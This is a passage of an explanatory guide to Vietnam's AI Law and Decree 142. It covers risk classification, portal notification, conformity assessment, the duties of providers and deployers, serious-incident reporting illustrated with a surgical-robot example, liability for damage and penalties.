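An AI tool that rejects job applicants is not high-risk, even if no human checks the rejections, because the list of high-risk systems has no entry for recruitment. It is probably not medium-risk either, since only the employer's staff use it and it does not communicate with applicants, so it is low-risk. If the tool also interviewed applicants by chat or video, it could become medium-risk, but only because they might mistake it for a person. The risk of unfair rejection would still not affect its tier.

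A system that rejects an airport worker's job application is not high-risk, which looks stranger beside the entry for aviation security cards. Under that entry, a system is high-risk if its AI assessment is the sole reason for refusing the worker a security card, without review by an assessment committee.

### The dossier, the notice and the AI portal

Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must prepare a classification dossier before putting the system into use. Tilleke & Gibbins describe its contents:

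- key information about the system and its intended purpose
- where and how it will operate, and whom it will affect
- the main kinds of input data
- measures to manage the risks.

The provider needs to include in the dossier only information that it can lawfully access and control, which helps a company that builds on another firm's model and knows little about how that firm trained it. As a rule, the provider can leave out its source code, its raw training data and the model's parameters, along with protected confidential information. Equivalent technical documents that follow international standards are acceptable too. If the system uses personal data, the provider can use its data protection impact assessment (the assessment of risks to personal data required by data protection law) in place of the dossier or as part of it.

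The provider then notifies the ministry of the result through the AI portal before the system is used. According to VCI Legal, it can fill in an electronic form or send the data automatically from its own software. The portal generates an identification code for the system and an electronic confirmation. The notice is a self-declaration, so the code shows only that the provider has filed it. A provider should not present the code to customers as official approval of the system or its tier.

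Low-risk systems do not require notification, though the AI Law encourages their developers to publish basic information. VietQ reports that systems for the internal work of Party bodies and political organisations, and those covered by state secrecy, defence or security, are exempt from notification and registration on the portal. The law firm Viet An Law describes a narrower exemption, from publication.

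The portal was still closed in early June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has opened since. A provider about to launch a medium-risk or high-risk system should ask the ministry how to file. If the portal is still closed, the provider should follow the decree's transitional provisions, complete the dossier before launch and keep dated proof of any attempt to notify. The provider must still classify the system on time, which does not require the portal.

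### Doubtful cases and later changes

When a provider asks the ministry for guidance on a doubtful case, the ministry bases its guidance on the system's technical dossier. Article 10 of the AI Law sets no deadline for the reply, so a provider should ask well before launch. A useful request would name the entry or exclusion in doubt and describe how the system works in practice, including who approves its outputs and whether that person can overrule the system.

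According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a provider must review a system's classification when a significant change materially alters the system's risks, when a serious incident reveals a higher risk, or when new rules or the authorities require it. For example, a bank that classified its payment system in September 2026 needed to check the result again once the thresholds in Circular 53 took effect in November.

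A deployer's changes can also trigger a review. Under the decree, these changes include adding a new function or purpose. In the loan example, the lender might stop using credit officers during a busy holiday season. The software would be the same, but loans above the threshold would make the system high-risk. The lender should contact the provider before making the change, because a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before use.

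If an inspection finds discrepancies or a dishonest declaration, Article 10 requires the authorities to order reclassification, additions to the dossier or a temporary suspension.

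## Assessing, supervising and answering for a high-risk system

Article 13 of the AI Law requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a listed system into use. The assessment checks the system against Article 14's requirements on risk management, data, records and human control. A system without a valid result may not operate, so a deployer should ask the provider for the result first.

### Conformity assessment

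Some listed systems need conformity certification, so a registered or recognised outside body must assess them. For the others, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the provider remains responsible for the result even if it hires one.

The appendix to Decision 33 lists the route for each of the 46 entries. Neither Rahmat Lim nor Tilleke & Gibbins reports how many need certification, so a provider has to look up its own entry.

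Certification may be hard to get. In May 2026, VCI Legal wrote that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems, and no later announcement appears to name one. The first deadline for listed systems is 1 March 2027. A provider that needs certification should ask the Ministry of Science and Technology which bodies it recognises before promising customers a launch date.

VCI Legal describes the procedure in four steps:

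1. The provider classifies the system and prepares the initial technical documents.
2. The provider or an outside body assesses the system on the basis of those documents.
3. The provider compiles the results in a dossier and publishes them on the AI portal.
4. Once the system is in use, its risks need continuous monitoring.

The ministry opened the portal on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. Providers should therefore also be able to file their classification notices there.

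It is less clear how an assessor should test a system. A February 2026 draft of the decree called for technical testing and an examination of the dossier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements*. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins still listed guidance on assessment methods as missing from the regime. If Vietnam has technical standards or regulations for a type of AI system, the assessment must also follow the rules on those standards.

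Viet An Law writes that both providers and deployers must carry out the assessment. Article 13 assigns self-assessment to the provider alone, but it makes the owner of an assessed system responsible for keeping it in conformity. A hospital that buys a surgical robot may therefore share this responsibility with the manufacturer.

A significant change to the system requires a new assessment. VCI Legal mentions changes to functions or data sources, and incidents, as triggers. Tilleke & Gibbins describes the trigger more narrowly, as a material change that affects the original result. Under either description, an update that changes how an exam-grading system weighs answers would need a new assessment, but a new login screen would not.

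The AI Law offers some help with the cost of assessment. Under Article 25, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies are to receive financial support for assessments, along with free sample dossiers and self-assessment tools. Under Article 21, the authorities can also recognise results from the AI sandbox as a conformity assessment.

### Duties of providers, deployers and users

The table combines Article 14 of the AI Law, from the National Assembly of Vietnam's English text, with Article 15 of Decree 142. Nam Dương's newspaper column *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* sets out Article 15 clause by clause.

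| Subject | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, assess and control risks; review the measures after significant changes | Manage risks during operation, following the provider's technical guidance | Follow operating procedures and safety measures |
| Data | Ensure that training, test and evaluation data are sound, suitable and representative | Keep data secure and confidential | No specific duty |
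| Records and explanations | Keep technical documents and operation logs; explain the system to the authorities | Explain operation, risk controls and incident handling to the authorities | No specific duty |
| Human control | Design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene | Maintain supervision and the ability to intervene | Do not unlawfully alter the system's features |
| Proper use | Tell the deployer the purpose, safe operating conditions and known risks | Keep to the stated purpose, conditions and limits; monitor for deviations | Follow technical instructions |
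| Public information | Give users and affected persons a general description and risk warnings | Give users and affected persons a general description and risk warnings | No specific duty |
| Incidents | Fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities | Record and report incidents and help to resolve them | Tell the deployer promptly |

The AI Law requires data quality only "within technical capabilities", and the decree requires it only as far as necessary to limit risks that come from the data. These limits help a provider that builds on another company's model and cannot inspect everything that went into it. The provider still needs to show what it did to find and limit errors, such as testing an exam-grading system on essays from different regions.

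Article 14 requires human control, but a person does not have to approve every output. For example, a bank's automatic payment system can make payments without approval, provided that staff can monitor and stop it.

The decree requires supervision that suits the level of risk. For a surgical robot, this presumably means that a surgeon can stop it at once. For an exam-grading system, it may be enough that teachers can correct marks before the university publishes them.

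Article 14 does not list any duties for developers. A company that trains a model and sells it to a provider, without putting its own name on the finished system, does not have to keep the technical documents that Article 14 requires. The provider has to keep them, so it should secure the developer's cooperation by contract. The English translation of Article 15 that Nam Dương quotes gives one duty to "the developer", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of "deployer" because the clause is about managing risks during deployment and operation. Developers appear mainly in Article 12, which requires them to act when a serious incident occurs.

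The rules for the other tiers are much lighter. Providers and deployers of medium-risk systems must meet the transparency rules in Article 11 and explain the system when the authorities ask during an inspection or after an incident. Article 15 of the AI Law requires an explanation of a low-risk system only if there are signs of a breach or an effect on people's rights and legitimate interests.

### Foreign providers and state agencies

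A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires conformity certification, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The local presence a foreign provider needs therefore depends on the certification route in the appendix to Decision 33.

Tilleke & Gibbins points out that Decree 142 doesn't explain how the stricter requirement applies to services supplied from abroad. For example, a Singapore company that offers an exam-grading system to Vietnamese universities over the internet would need at least a contact point. If the system's entry requires certification, appointing a representative would be simpler than opening an office, and the wording of Article 14 allows either.

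A state agency that operates a high-risk system has an extra duty under Article 27 to prepare an impact assessment report covering the risks, the measures to control them, and the arrangements for human supervision and intervention. The agency is responsible for the report's honesty and completeness, and under the rules the report must be published, except for state secrets, trade secrets and personal data.

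The same duty applies to other systems with a significant impact on human rights, social justice or public interests. This partly fills a gap in the high-risk list. A system that assesses applications for ordinary welfare benefits is not on the list, but an agency using it may still have to write a report.

Article 27 also provides that AI does not replace the authority of public decision-makers, who are responsible for reviewing its results. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes systems that approve or reject applications in ethnic and religious affairs without review by the competent authority. Being on the list does not make such use lawful, and an agency that lets a system decide alone could breach Article 27 even if the system has passed its conformity assessment.

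### Reporting serious incidents

Article 12 applies to serious incidents in every risk tier. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, promptly report it and help resolve it.

Decree 142 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to Viet An Law, the first report is due within 72 hours of confirmation for emergencies and loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A follow-up report on the results of the repair or other remedy is due within 15 days of the first report. Both reports go through the AI portal.

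A company must confirm an incident as soon as it has enough initial information, so it cannot delay the deadline by waiting for a full investigation. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault.

Other summaries describe the deadlines differently. According to MLex, the 72 hours run from discovery and apply to all serious incidents, while "other incidents" must be reported within five working days. VCI Legal mentions only the 72 hours. Until the ministry clarifies the rule, reporting any serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it is safest. MLex says the drafts were even stricter.

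Viet An Law writes that the deployer takes over the reporting if nobody can reach the provider, whereas Tilleke & Gibbins says both must report. A deployer should therefore ask for proof that the provider has reported and file its own report if there is none. The provider and deployer must both preserve the relevant logs and data, and may also have to report separately under cybersecurity, personal data or sector-specific rules.

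#### Near misses

The AI Law and the decree define a serious incident differently. Article 3 of the law covers events that cause, or are "likely to cause", significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to property, the environment, cybersecurity or public order. It also covers disruption of critical information systems related to national security. According to Viet An Law's summary, the decree requires the event to have caused one of several consequences, such as death, severe harm to health, significant property damage or severe disruption of essential services.

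Suppose a surgical robot's arm swings towards a patient and a nurse stops it a centimetre away. This is probably a serious incident under the law, which includes events likely to cause significant damage, but not under the decree, which requires damage to have occurred. The law ranks above the decree, so the provider cannot safely rely on the decree's definition alone.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the decree reduces the gap by requiring a deployer that detects a risk of serious damage to limit the risk and notify both the provider and the competent authority. Under this rule, the hospital would have to report the near miss even if the 72-hour deadline did not apply.

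#### Example: a surgical robot that injures a patient

A hospital starts using an AI surgical robot in October 2026. The robot operates on patients and adjusts its own settings without medical staff confirming each relevant change, so it is on the list. Under the transition in Decision 33, the hospital and the provider must comply by 1 March 2027.

On 9 March 2027, the robot leaves its planned path and cuts an artery. The surgeon stops the robot and repairs the artery, but the patient needs a second operation. The incident counts as severe harm to health and probably also as a loss of control, so the 72-hour deadline applies.

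| Date in March 2027 | Step or deadline |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9, 10:00 | The robot injures the patient. The hospital stops using it, saves the logs and calls the provider. |
| Wednesday 10, 16:00 | The logs show that the robot left its planned path, and the provider confirms a serious incident. |
| Friday 12, 09:00 | The provider files the first report through the AI portal. |
| Friday 12, 10:00 | 72 hours end, counted from discovery. |
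| Saturday 13, 16:00 | 72 hours end, counted from confirmation. |
| Wednesday 17 | Five working days end, if the incident was serious but not urgent. |
| Saturday 27 | The follow-up report is due, 15 days after the first report. |

The provider files the report on Friday morning, which meets the deadline under every interpretation. If the provider had not answered the hospital's calls, the hospital would have had to file the report itself.

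The provider then replaces the software that steers the robot's arm. This is a significant change, so the robot needs a new conformity assessment before the hospital uses it again. If the robot's entry requires certification, an outside body must carry out the new assessment too.

### Inspection and suspension

Article 10 sets a different level of supervision for each tier. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, at intervals the law does not specify, and whenever there are signs of a violation. They supervise medium-risk systems through reports, sample tests or assessments by independent organisations. They check low-risk systems only after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it.

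During an inspection, companies must hand over technical dossiers, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident. This is more than the classification dossier contains. Providers generally do not have to submit training data before launch, but they should keep it, or at least secure access to it, in case of an inspection.

Article 14 gives source code more protection. However, Article 31 lists source code and algorithms among the information that officials must keep confidential, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain them. Requests must be necessary and proportionate. The authorities must publish inspection conclusions and decisions on fines, so a company's reputation may suffer even if the fine is small.

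The authorities can suspend a system after an incident or a dishonest classification. After an incident, they can also order a new evaluation. A suspension could harm a hospital or airport that depends on the system far more than a fine would, so such places need a way to continue without it.

### Who pays for damage

Article 29 sets the general rule that anyone who breaks the AI Law and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. If the robot's manufacturer skipped the conformity assessment, and a fault that the assessment would have found injured the patient, the patient could claim against the manufacturer.

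Under an additional rule for high-risk systems, the deployer must compensate the victim if a system causes damage even though everyone managed, operated and used it properly. In the example, the hospital would have to pay the patient even if it followed every instruction and the surgeon reacted as fast as anyone could. Article 29 names the deployer as the party that pays, though Tilleke & Gibbins describes the rule as strict liability that applies "even when the provider is fully compliant", which might suggest that the provider does.

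This rule helps victims. An injured patient, for example, knows which hospital treated them and does not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The rule is harder on deployers, who usually have less control over a system's design than the provider. After paying, the deployer can ask the provider, the developer or another party for reimbursement "if there is an agreement between the parties". A hospital that buys a robot without such an agreement may have to cover the whole cost, so it should negotiate a reimbursement clause before signing.

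The deployer does not have to pay under this rule if:

- the damage was entirely the result of the victim's intentional fault
- the damage occurred through force majeure or in emergency circumstances, unless another law provides otherwise.

A victim who was careless but did not cause the injury intentionally, such as a patient who forgot to mention an earlier operation, can still claim compensation. The AI Law does not define "emergency circumstances", and a hospital might argue that any emergency operation qualifies. This would leave many surgical patients without protection, so a court may well read the exception more narrowly.

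An attacker who hacks a system must pay for the damage, and a provider or deployer whose fault let the attacker in is jointly liable. A hospital that left the robot's default password unchanged could therefore have to compensate a patient for the damage even if it cannot identify the attacker.

The no-fault rule applies only to high-risk systems. Diagnostic software is not on the list, so a patient harmed by it has to rely on the general rule in Article 29 and ordinary civil law.

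### Fines

Article 29 allows administrative fines and criminal liability but sets no amounts, leaving the details of administrative penalties to the Government. Two guides by the compliance software company AesirX, *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance* and *Decision 33 High-Risk AI List*, confirm that neither Decree 142 nor Decision 33 sets fines.

The Government has since adopted Decree 401/2026, which sets penalties for the digital technology industry and may cover AI. The maximum fines are 100 million dong (about $4,000) for individuals and 200 million dong for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The maximum for organisations is a tenth of the fixed maximum in the November 2025 bill. The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ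 số* (2026).

It is unclear whether Decree 401 covers breaches of the AI Law. The offences that Báo Điện tử Chính phủ describes include failing to supply information to the industry's database, with fines of 10 to 60 million dong, and deliberately supporting illegal activity in the industry, with fines of 90 to 140 million dong. These relate to the Law on Digital Technology Industry, and the AI Law repealed that law's chapter on AI. Báo Văn Hóa tags its article with "penalties for AI violations", but this is only weak evidence that the decree also covers breaches of the AI Law. A provider should check the decree's full text for offences such as using a high-risk system without a conformity assessment.

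Other decrees may apply to particular breaches:

- Decree 330/2026, issued on 19 August, sets penalties for violations of the rules on cybersecurity and personal data, according to GenK's *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính* (2026). It could apply to a company that trains a system on unlawfully collected personal data.
- Decree 415/2026 covers science, technology and technology transfer, including breaches of the rules on controlled testing, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). It may therefore apply to companies in the AI sandbox, which Article 21 of the AI Law places partly under the law on science, technology and innovation.
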